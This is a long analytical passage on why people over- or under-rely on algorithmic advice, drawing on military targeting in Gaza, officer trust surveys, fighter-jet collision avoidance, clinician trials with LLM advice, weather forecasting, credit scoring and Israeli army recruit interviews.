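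Other soldiers have not shown the same preference. West Point cadets who identified drawings of aircraft treated advice from an AI and from a person almost alike. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments on ethical choices in battle in which AI input made no detectable difference, apparently because participants were confident in their own perception. Cadets face little blame for mislabelling a drawing, so if blame partly explains the Israeli gap, the gap should be larger in decisions about strikes than in a recognition test. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that blame is part of the cause.

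### Reports from Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have described approving an algorithm's targets with little scrutiny rather than resisting its advice. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazines +972 and Local Call, based on interviews with six officers. They said that a system called Lavender had identified as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each proposed target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Sources also said an internal check had suggested that about one identification in ten was wrong.

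The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a lawful target. It also says that analysts must independently investigate each suggestion from its target-generation system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), and get an authorised officer's approval.

The testimony and the experiments do not strictly contradict each other. The experiments compare machine advice with human advice but take place outside combat. The officers were describing real strikes, but nobody knows whether they would have spent longer on a list that human analysts had drawn up. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching them, which is possible.

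A lack of time does not fully explain such short checks. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 6,170 hours, which 20 officers working 12 hours a day could finish in 26 days. An army at war could find 20 officers if it considered the checks important enough.

Blame may help to explain the difference. Two of the sources alleged that early rules allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians alongside a junior militant. If that is true, senior officers had already decided how much civilian harm was acceptable, and a junior officer who approved such a strike was following the rules. She would have had to justify refusing. Participants in an experiment who must decide each strike for themselves have no such rules to protect them from blame, so someone who is cautious in an experiment might still approve strikes with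 little scrutiny in the war.

### What oversight did to senior officers' trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied people much closer to high command. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the country draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. Details such as who regulated the technology and how much control humans kept varied at random. Trust is shown here on a scale from 0 to 1.

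Officers trusted the technology about 0.09 more under international regulation than under none. Trust averaged 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under domestic regulation. It averaged 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous, and was lower still for fully autonomous strikes. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

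Lushenko also reports that officers who endorsed congressional approval of military AI trusted it more, by 0.14. This evidence is weaker because the descriptions did not vary congressional approval at random, so the figure reflects a correlation between two of the officers' attitudes. It is also statistically significant only at the 10% level (p < 0.10).

He suggests that approval by political authorities may help shield commanders from blame. That would explain the results, but officers might also see regulation as a sign that somebody had tested the technology properly. The survey's questions were about trust, not blame. Officers were also given only a description of a technology and its results, with no recommendation to accept or reject, so the survey can't show that they would follow advice more readily if Congress had approved the system.

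### What a commander answers for

The term "command responsibility" has two meanings. In everyday military use, it means that a commander answers for everything her unit does or fails to do. She can delegate the work of checking targets, but she remains responsible for the result.

The term is narrower in international criminal law. A commander is guilty if people under her control commit war crimes, she knew or should have known about the crimes, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so this doctrine does not make her guilty of the software's mistakes. She could still be guilty under it if she knew that her officers were committing crimes by approving attacks on people they had made no effort to identify, and she let them continue.

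When a commander orders a strike herself, she also answers for her own decision. She must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and a court would judge her by the information reasonably available to her at the time. An honest and reasonable mistake is not normally a war crime. A recommendation from a well-tested system could help her show that her mistake was reasonable. It would help much less if she knew that the system was wrong one time in ten and approved the strike in 20 seconds.

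The commander can't claim that the machine made the decision either. The legal scholar Tal Mimran, quoted by AFCEA, describes the Gospel as a support tool for commanders "who may choose to disregard the recommendations". Because she is free to reject a recommendation, she is responsible for the choice.

### Is deference safer for an officer or a physician?

An officer's legal risk in rejecting the software's advice depends on what it recommends. Shereshevsky points out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not oblige anyone to attack them all. An officer who refuses a recommended strike therefore breaks no law of war, although she may be disobeying an order. A physician is less protected, because a patient can sue her for withholding a treatment as well as for giving one.

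| What the expert did | Physician, if the patient comes to harm | Officer deciding on a strike, if she was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to act | Some protection, especially if the treatment was standard | Must justify the deaths, but can point to an approved system |
| Rejected advice to act | More blame if the treatment was standard | Little legal risk, but superiors may want an explanation |
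| Followed advice not to act | Some protection if waiting was standard | Little legal risk |
| Rejected advice not to act | More blame if waiting was standard | The most legal risk, because there was a warning on record |

The law therefore gives an officer more reason than a physician has to reject a machine's recommendation to act. It also gives her a strong reason to comply when software warns that a building is a school. Both reasons favor not striking, whether or not the software is accurate. An officer who responds to them might look averse to algorithms in an experiment like the Israeli one, where the advice concerned possible strikes, but very trusting in one where the software warned about civilians.

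In practice, the legal risk of approving a bad strike may be small. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel, with penalties that included removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon punished no one. Both cases suggest that a bad strike is more likely to harm an officer's career than to send her to prison, though neither shows how investigators would treat an officer who had relied on AI.

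Software can also make it harder to decide whom to blame. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* warns that system errors, cognitive bias and speed can distort accountability. An article in Lawfare suggests that insufficient or inappropriate data probably led to the strike on the Iranian school, and argues that the American military needs an institutional commitment to using AI responsibly. If the fault lay in an old database, the officer who approved the strike could say she had followed the procedure, and the people who maintained the database could say they had not chosen the target. Following the software would then be safer for each of them than if she had to answer for the whole result.

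The public may also be willing to blame the machine. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) used survey experiments to study how a machine's autonomy affects how much Americans blame drone operators for mistakes that kill civilians. Lushenko cites it among research on people's tendency to blame machines for mistakes made by humans and machines together. But a commander's superiors decide whether she is promoted, and they know that she could have refused.

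Those superiors' expectations may therefore matter more than the law. Before software produced long lists of targets, nobody could blame an officer for failing to strike a building that no analyst had found. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that target production in Gaza had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day. When an officer declines to strike a target on such a list, her superiors can now count the refusal. Following the software is safer for her if they judge her by the number of strikes, but refusing is safer if they investigate every civilian death and never ask about missed targets.

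No experiment appears to have tested whether officers lose standing with their peers for relying on AI. A commander might lose less than a physician, because commanders are expected to take advice from a staff. An intelligence analyst might lose more, because identifying targets is the analyst's own job. Lushenko notes that leaders set the culture in which their subordinates adopt new tools, so a general who openly uses the software could make subordinates embarrassed not to use it.

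In air defence, a ship's captain can be blamed for holding fire as well as for firing. If she rejects the software's correct warning of an incoming missile, the missile may kill her crew, and an inquiry will find the warning in the ship's records. If she fires at an airliner because the software misidentified it as a missile, she will have to explain that too. Because she can't protect her career by always choosing not to act, the risk of blame gives her a stronger incentive to work out whether the software is right than it gives an officer who can simply leave a name on a list.

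## What makes individuals rely on algorithms, and when they rely too much

An officer may want to follow good advice and still reject it, because she saw the software fail last week or has already made up her mind. Researchers have tested ways to make people rely more on good algorithms. Most have some effect, but several would increase reliance on a bad algorithm just as much.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

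In 2018, three years after they named algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published a remedy. In the paper's first experiment, participants forecast how well students had done on a standardised maths test, and accurate forecasts earned a bonus. The researchers told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then let them choose between its forecasts and their own. The share who chose the model was 32% when they had to use its forecasts unchanged and 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

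Another experiment in the paper varied how far people could adjust the model's forecasts, and the size of the limit made little difference to whether they used the model. People seemed to want some control, but not necessarily a lot. Their forecasts were also more accurate when they could make adjustments, because more of them used the model.

Small adjustments do little damage even when they are worthless. Suppose that the model's errors are typically 20 percentiles, and that a user moves every forecast up or down by 2 at random. The typical error becomes

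√(20² + 2²) = 20.1

If she moves every forecast by 10, it becomes 22.4. An army could let logistics officers adjust a forecast of ammunition use by a few per cent and lose almost no accuracy.

A tight limit on adjustments prevents users from correcting a forecast enough when they know a decisive fact. Meehl's formula gave the professor with the broken leg a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema, and lowering it by 0.1 would still leave it at 0.74. Officers would therefore also need a right to override the algorithm. The remedy also requires a numerical output to adjust. An officer either approves or rejects a strike, but she can change its timing or the weapon, which might satisfy the same wish for control.

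How much control people want depends on the decision. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) asked 841 people to compare algorithms and human agents that offered different amounts of control and different benefits, in financial and romantic matters. They found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. People weighed control against better results, and did so differently for money and romance. Studies of exam forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to how much control an officer wants over a decision to fire.

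### Practice and visible improvement

Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecast makes them more willing to rely on it even without feedback, but they need feedback to learn to trust an algorithm through use. The rock-paper-scissors players in the experiment by Gill and colleagues had better feedback than most officers ever get and played 50 rounds against the algorithm before receiving any advice, yet many still used the algorithm too little.

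Players relied on the advice more if they were more familiar with algorithms or had more experience of the game. Earlier studies of other tasks had mostly found that experience in the subject reduced reliance, or that people with moderate experience relied on algorithms most. Players also rejected more advice when their opponent was an algorithm, which could matter to a headquarters that believes the enemy is using AI.

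Gill and colleagues cite a field study in which store managers kept their original attitude to an algorithm even after it had given them good results. In another, diabetes patients relied more on an algorithm's advice after making mistakes of their own. People may be more persuaded by their own mistakes than by an algorithm's success, but only if they find out about those mistakes. Even then the effect is uncertain, since participants in the airline experiment who saw only their own errors were not clearly more willing to bet on the model.

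People also tend to think that humans learn from mistakes and machines do not, so they might keep trusting an algorithm that visibly improves. Berger and colleagues tested this in 2021 and found that people who had become familiar with an adviser that made errors relied on it less if it was an algorithm than if it was a person. Showing people that the algorithm could learn offset this effect.

Real improvements are harder to notice. Suppose that an update raises software's accuracy from 80% to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false finding, an officer would need about

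(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

recommendations from each version, and she would have to know which were right. An officer who sees 20 from each can expect four errors before the update and two after it, a difference that luck could easily produce or hide. The developers would do better to run both versions on the same test cases and show her the scores. They should also tell her which errors are new, because an update can make her knowledge of the old version's weaknesses misleading.

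### Explanations

If software shows why it labelled a building a headquarters, an officer can check the reasons without waiting for the result of a strike. Explanations are therefore attractive where feedback is slow. In an experiment with Israeli soldiers, providing source data narrowed the gap in approval between machine and human advice, but the experiment did not measure accuracy.

A wrong recommendation can also come with a persuasive explanation. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made users think critically and check the output independently.

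An explanation is therefore most useful when it contains something the officer can check. If she is told that "radio traffic from this building rose on Tuesday," she can check the records. She has nothing to look up if she is told that "the pattern of activity is consistent with a headquarters," but the statement may still make her more confident.

### Which remedies work across settings

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effects from 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. Remedies that changed the setting in which people and algorithms interact worked better than those aimed at the person or the algorithm, with an average effect of 0.55.

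Suppose half of a group would rely on an algorithm without any remedy, and willingness to rely on it follows a bell curve. An effect of 0.23 standard deviations would raise the share who rely on it to about 59%, and one of 0.55 would raise it to about 71%. The average remedy helps, but many people would still not rely on the algorithm.

Two of the ideas that Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising take very little effort: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither requires users to see how any recommendation turned out, which makes both easy to use in a headquarters but also means they could raise trust in software that is wrong half the time.

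The number of satisfied users can be especially misleading. If ten officers test the software and 90 others adopt it because those ten liked it, the hundredth officer hears that 99 colleagues find it useful, even though only ten of them tested it.

### Fighter pilots and the system that takes the controls

Military pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control when a crash is imminent, levels the wings, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of these crashes.

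Air Force slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) date the system's development back to at least 1983 and describe "fierce resistance from the pilot community". Earlier systems had only issued warnings, which were prone to false alarms and useless to an unconscious pilot. The new system could take control of the aircraft from a pilot who knew what she was doing.

The engineers responded by putting non-interference ahead of preventing crashes. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. To find out what pilots would regard as a nuisance, the engineers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later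 than they meant to.

The engineers measured these limits in seconds before impact, where earlier designers had used height. Suppose pilots consider a recovery too early if it starts more than five seconds before impact, and the aircraft needs three seconds to clear the ground. The system then has two seconds, which the engineers call the nuisance budget, in which to act without annoying the pilot or letting the aircraft hit the ground. An alert pilot will normally have pulled up before then, so the system rarely contradicts her.

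Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. The pilots also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because it performed the same manoeuvre they had learned. Two arrows on the display move together as the system prepares to act, so pilots are not surprised when it intervenes. Pilots can switch the system off, so an order to install it would not have saved anyone whose system was off.

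The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and it had saved two pilots within four months, an Air Force programme manager told Air Force Magazine. The slides show four saves by 2017. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* now credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

AOPA, an association of American pilots, quoted Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the system, as describing "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of its introduction. Skoog had spent years promoting the technology, and this was his impression rather than a measurement. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) later surveyed 142 operational pilots for *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* and linked trust to the pilot, the situation and what the pilot had learned about the system. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler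 and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of fieldwork. A single survey and a set of interviews can explain why pilots trust the system, but they cannot confirm that opinion reversed within weeks. The saves are much stronger evidence that the system works than Skoog's remark is that pilots changed their minds.

Few pilots will ever be saved by the system themselves, so most must have learned about it from tests, training and other pilots' escapes. Those escapes are convincing because it is clear that the pilots would otherwise have crashed. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada. The system took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other.

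A commander who cancels an attack because software forecasts failure gets no such proof, because nobody will find out whether the attack would have failed. The forecast also comes days ahead and contradicts a plan she made while fully conscious. The pilots' case therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that people can come to trust a machine that acts within seconds on an unmistakable danger and otherwise does not intervene.

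Some military software could copy the method. A supply system could sound an alarm only when stocks fell below the level at which experienced officers said they would reorder. Officers would then be more likely to see the alarm as a useful reminder than as interference.

Pilots can trust even this system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects it to save her every time may fly more aggressively, and that the arrows could help her judge how close to the ground she can go. If the system prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into situations that would otherwise be fatal 50 times as often to cancel its benefit, but only twice as often if it prevented half.

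### Does knowing more about AI help?

A little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more than no knowledge or a lot of knowledge would. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, with the aircraft-recognition task that the West Point cadets later did. They tested people's knowledge of AI, asked about their familiarity and experience with it, and estimated how often people changed their answers after advice from an AI.

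| Measure of AI background | People with the least | At the peak | People with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people with no background would distrust AI, people with a little would trust it too much, and experts would fall in between. On every measure, reliance peaked among people with a middling amount of background, but only the results for familiarity fit the whole prediction. On the other measures, people with the most background changed their answers less often than people with the least. That could reflect sound judgement or stronger aversion.

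The experiment can't show which, because the AI's advice was right or wrong at random and the percentages count every change of answer, good or bad. The participants also did little better than chance, getting 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by switching to the AI's answer after being told it is well tested, even if its advice turns out to be random.

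The estimates for the most knowledgeable people also rest on few cases, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. And people who choose to learn about AI may differ from others in ways unrelated to what they learned. To find out whether a short AI course makes officers overconfident, an army would have to randomly choose who takes it first, then test everyone with a mixture of right and wrong advice.

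### Physicians who followed wrong advice

Two trials in medicine used such a mixture. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken 20 hours of training in AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

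Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group must have scored about 62% on the altered ones, 23 points lower than the first group.

Automation bias may explain only part of the 23-point difference. The second group received wrong advice on those cases, but it also lacked the correct advice the first group had. If physicians with no advice would have scored 70%, for example, then 15 of the 23 points would come from lacking good advice and only 8 from being misled. The trial had no group without AI, so the true split is unknown. It also had no physicians without the training, so it can't show whether the training helped, only that 20 hours of it did not make physicians immune to bad advice.

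The same team then tested a way to make physicians more cautious about AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, this group saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average verdict of three language models from different families.

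The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be anything from slight to large. Qazi and colleagues tested both cues together, so it is unclear whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything. The light is the more plausible cause, because physicians could use it to see which recommendations to doubt.

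How reliable this kind of light is depends on the models that check the advice. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that the light turns red for 8 of those and for 5 correct ones. Of the 87 recommendations with a green light, 2 are wrong, or about 2%. But if the checking models share most of the adviser's mistakes, the light might turn red for only 3 of the wrong recommendations and still for 5 correct ones. Then 7 of the 92 green lights are wrong, or about 8%, which is hardly better than the 10% without a light, and a user who has learned to relax at green may check less than before. Three other models are unlikely to share errors that researchers plant in one model's advice, but an enemy's decoy could lead all four to make the same mistake.

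### The Patriot shootdowns and the approvals in Gaza

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They also describe a chain of human failures and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

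That practice makes the case a doubtful example of individual automation bias. Even a crew member who distrusted the system would have been working with settings that favoured its output, and would have had to go against normal procedure in the short time before a missile could strike. Training her to be more sceptical would have helped only if the procedure gave her time to act on her doubts. The *Vincennes* crew, by contrast, shot down an airliner although their equipment had correct data about it. Simply making crews trust machines more, or less, would make one of these two disasters more likely.

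The reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza raise a similar question about individuals and their orders. Kahn and colleagues write that early reports that officers had only seconds to decide on targets from Lavender were "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they argue that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

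They make this point in a footnote and rely on one newspaper investigation, while the original reports rely on six anonymous officers. Neither is strong enough to refute the other. The two accounts are also partly compatible. Commanders could have accepted a known error rate, and officers could then have approved each name in seconds because commanders had already made the decision that mattered. Kahn and colleagues say that when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault, not a biased operator.

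Speed is a poor measure of scrutiny. An officer might need only 20 seconds to check a name that an analyst had already studied for an hour, or she could spend ten minutes on a file without questioning it. The share of recommendations that officers rejected would be a better measure. If the reported error rate of one in ten is right, careful checking should have led them to reject at least several names in every hundred. If they rejected only one in a thousand, the checks were not working. The Israeli military could calculate this share from its records, but it does not appear to have published it.

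### Why one person can make both mistakes

The same person can reject good advice too often and accept bad advice too often, because the two mistakes happen in different cases. Suppose an officer disagrees with some of her software's yes-or-no recommendations. Among those, she rejects 40% of the correct ones and accepts 30% of the wrong ones.

A remedy might make her more willing to follow the software whatever it recommends, or it might help her tell good advice from bad. The last two columns below show how often she would end up with the right answer when she and the software disagree.

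| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct if the software is right in 70% of disagreements | Correct if it is right in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60% | 30% | 63% | 67% |
| More willing | 80% | 50% | 71% | 59% |
| Better at telling | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Making a user more willing to rely on software helps if the software is good and does harm if it is bad. Telling her how many colleagues like the system probably has this effect. The coloured lights, when they work, help her recognise when the software is wrong. Practice can have either effect, depending on whether she learns that the software is usually right or learns when it is wrong.

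Kahn and colleagues also conclude from the West Point experiment that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce aversion. Their measure of aversion is too flawed to prove this, but the conclusion holds without it. An officer who ignored every recommendation would never follow bad advice but would also reject all the good advice.

The same system can also lead one person to make both mistakes. A watch officer who has heard a hundred false alarms may ignore the next alarm, yet trust the system's silence too much and assume that the sky is clear. Reducing false alarms would correct the first mistake, but if engineers did this by making the system less sensitive, it would miss more threats, and its silence would deserve even less trust.

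Over-reliance can persist even when software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who reviews 50 recommendations a day from software that is right 90% of the time gets about five wrong ones daily. If the software is right 99.9% of the time, she gets a wrong one about every 20 working days, and she may have stopped checking for errors by then.

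Exercises could keep her in practice. Trainers could mix wrong recommendations in with correct ones, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons, and tell her immediately afterwards which were wrong. They would need to score the wrong recommendations she caught separately from the right ones she accepted, because an officer who approved everything could get a good combined score when most of the recommendations were right.

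## How whole professions came to accept algorithms

The remedies discussed so far are meant to change how one person responds to advice. But some professions now use algorithms routinely because an employer, a competitor or a regulator changed how the work was done, regardless of what individual experts thought.

### Weather forecasters and sixty years of scores

In 1966 the US National Weather Service began scoring its local offices' forecasts of rain and of daily high and low temperatures, and comparing them with guidance that a national centre had sent to the offices. At first the centre's forecasters wrote this guidance. Statistical formulas replaced them for temperature in April 1970 and for rain in January 1972, according to *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output* (Dallavalle and Dagostaro, 2004). The formulas correct the output of a computer model of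 the atmosphere. If the model has usually been two degrees too warm in Chicago on winter mornings, the formula takes two degrees off.

In 1966, when people also made the centre's forecasts, the local offices' temperature forecasts were off by 4.0°F on average and the centre's by 5.3°F. By 1976 the local offices' average error had fallen to 3.6°F, but the centre's guidance had improved much faster, to 3.7°F. National Weather Service (1981) also reports the percentage by which the forecasters' errors were smaller than the formulas' each year. Each forecast covered three successive 12-hour periods.

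| Year from April | Temperature, first period | Temperature, third period | Rain, first period | Rain, third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 17.7% | 6.4% | 11.6% | 0.9% |
| 1974 | 11.1% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 0.8% |
| 1975 | 6.7% | 2.8% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| 1976 | 3.9% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| 1977 | 5.6% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% |

The lead shrank in every column except the last. One reason for the exception may be that some offices had started competing with each other.

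Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, worried about the opposite of algorithm aversion. He ran scientific services in the Weather Service's Western Region, and he complained that many forecasters could now accept the automated guidance, put it into words and go home. He called this "meteorological cancer". He partly blamed the fact that forecasters who departed from the guidance usually faced criticism when they were wrong but seldom got praise when they were right.

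In December 1975 Snellman's region began sending its offices a weekly ranking of how far their rain forecasts had improved on the guidance. That winter the forecasters increased their lead over the guidance and issued the region's best rain forecasts yet. This was a single winter with no comparison group, and Snellman wanted the programme to succeed. But the incentive was sensible, because an office could rise in the ranking only by departing from the guidance when it had good reason to.

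The result still depended on the choice of score. By the official measure, forecasters and formulas were about equally good at predicting conditions at airports. Snellman objected that the forecasters had predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud came below 1,000 feet, and the formulas only 11%. These percentages leave out false alarms, so the forecasters may just have predicted low cloud more often, though pilots might prefer forecasts that do.

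By 2003 a simple average of several formulas had caught up with the forecasters. Baars, Mass and Albright compared forecasts for 30 cities from July to early November of that year in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*. The average of four sets of guidance missed the temperature by 2.29°F, and the forecasters by 2.35°F. The average was also slightly better on rain. It was more accurate even on days when the temperature changed by at least 10°F, when an expert might be expected to see an exception coming. On those days the average missed by 3.48°F and the forecasters by 3.64°F.

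A forecaster could easily have missed this, because the best single set of guidance had an error of 2.56°F, clearly larger than hers. The official comparisons used one set at a time, and not always the newest or most accurate. In those comparisons, Dallavalle and Dagostaro still found forecasters consistently ahead on daytime highs in 2004.

Forecasters' remaining lead became harder to keep as the guidance improved. *The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* (Ruth, Glahn and colleagues, 2009) reports that managers were interested in having forecasters rely more on guidance for days four to seven. In *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts*, Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth (2015) tested formulas based on a European weather model, which forecasters did not yet have. Between 2012 and 2014, these formulas beat the official forecasts on overnight lows and rain, and nearly matched them on daytime highs. Mass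 (2018) concluded that human forecasters could not, on average, beat the best objective systems.

The Weather Service then made its National Blend of Models, which combines many models and corrects their recent errors, the starting point for forecasters. In February 2020, the agency announced a new version meant to give its 122 local offices a consistent starting point (National Weather Service, 2020). Accuracy was only one reason for the change. A training course from UCAR, a consortium of American universities, quotes the argument that starting with the national picture is sounder than piecing one together from 122 local analyses.

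According to *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026), by April 2026 the blend served as the national forecast for days four to seven across the mainland United States, with only minor edits by a national centre in consultation with local offices. For earlier days, local offices start from the blend and make their own changes. Manikin and Rudack add that the service will soon pursue a national process for those days too.

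Forecasters also still do some less obvious work. For visibility and snowfall, there is no reliable record of true conditions from which to calculate weights, so forecasters and researchers choose the weights themselves. Someone also has to notice when the blend goes wrong. In the first heat wave of the year, for example, it can apply corrections based on late winter and make an already hot forecast too hot. Ruth and colleagues describe a similar failure in 2007, when a fault in the underlying model probably spoiled the guidance for overnight lows, though the local forecasts did not appear to suffer.

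### Lenders and credit scores

American loan officers once relied heavily on interviews, references and what they knew of an applicant's reputation. In 1941 the economist David Durand showed that statistics could help separate good loans from bad ones, and in 1958 the firm Fair, Isaac sold its first credit-scoring system. But many lenders kept using judgement for years. Credit cards made this harder, because they brought in far more applications than officers could consider one by one.

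Regulation also favoured formulas. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress extended it to race, age and other characteristics in 1976. Under the rules that followed, a lender could give points for age only in a statistically sound scoring system, and could not count old age against an applicant. A lender with a formula could also show a regulator exactly how it had reached a decision, which was difficult for a loan officer who had relied on an impression.

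In 1989 Fair, Isaac introduced a general credit score based on credit bureaus' records, so even a lender with little data of its own could use it. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages from lenders, began encouraging lenders to use credit scores and introduced their own automated underwriting software. Because banks needed to sell their mortgages, they had reason to use the scores even if their loan officers distrusted them.

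In 2002 Freddie Mac's economists reported that its software had predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters and would have approved more borrowers. Freddie Mac owned the software, so this was not an independent test. In 2013 the economists Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin estimated that credit scoring had raised a large car-finance company's profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. Profits also became more similar across the company's dealerships, which suggests that the scores made up for differences in local judgement.

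Lenders find out quickly if a competitor has a better method, even if they have never read Meehl. Suppose that two banks each make 100,000 loans a year and lose $5,000 on every default. If 5% of the first bank's borrowers default and 4% of the second bank's do, the second bank loses $5 million less on each year's loans. It can use that money to offer cheaper loans to the safest applicants, which leaves the first bank with riskier ones.

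Loan officers kept a role in borderline cases and in larger business loans, where there is more to know about each borrower. Many lenders also let them override the score but record each override, so managers can see how those loans turn out.

However, competition can spread a formula after it has stopped working. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig found that models based on earlier American mortgages underestimated defaults in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. By then, lenders sold most of their loans to investors, who saw only certain facts about each borrower, so lenders had less reason to check anything else. Borrowers who looked the same on paper had become riskier. The formula's wide use had helped change the behaviour it was meant to predict, even though nobody was trying to make its predictions wrong, as an enemy would.

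### The Israeli army's recruit interviews

In 1955 the Israeli army asked Daniel Kahneman, then a 21-year-old lieutenant, to redesign the interview it used to place recruits. Interviewers had been chatting with each recruit for 15 minutes and then predicting where he would do well. These predictions compared badly with the soldiers' performance a few months later, according to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011). The physicist Freeman Dyson writes in *How to Dispel Your Illusions* that the interviewers still trusted their own judgement after seeing the statistics.

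Kahneman had read Meehl's book, published the year before. He chose six traits, such as sociability and sense of duty, and wrote factual questions about each. Interviewers had to rate a recruit on one trait before asking about the next, so that a good impression on one was less likely to affect the others. A formula would then combine the six ratings.

The interviewers "came close to mutiny", in Kahneman's words (quoted in Junk, 2012, *Intuition vs. Science*), and complained that he was turning them into robots. He kept the six ratings but, as a concession, let interviewers finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving him an overall score.

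Kahneman reported the results more than 50 years later in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The sum of the six ratings predicted commanders' later evaluations of the soldiers much better than the old interviews had, though far from perfectly. To his surprise, the intuitive score predicted them just as well as the sum did, so he gave the two equal weight. He gives no correlations, so the size of the improvement over the old interviews is unclear.

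Combining two equally good scores can help even if they overlap. Suppose that each has a correlation of 0.30 with performance and that they have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If they are on the same scale, the correlation of their average with performance is

0.30 × √(2 / (1 + 0.5)) = 0.35

The interviewers' intuition had failed in the old interviews but worked in the new ones, probably because they now formed their overall view after collecting the same relevant facts about every recruit. The formula also limited the damage from a poor hunch, because intuition supplied only half of the result.

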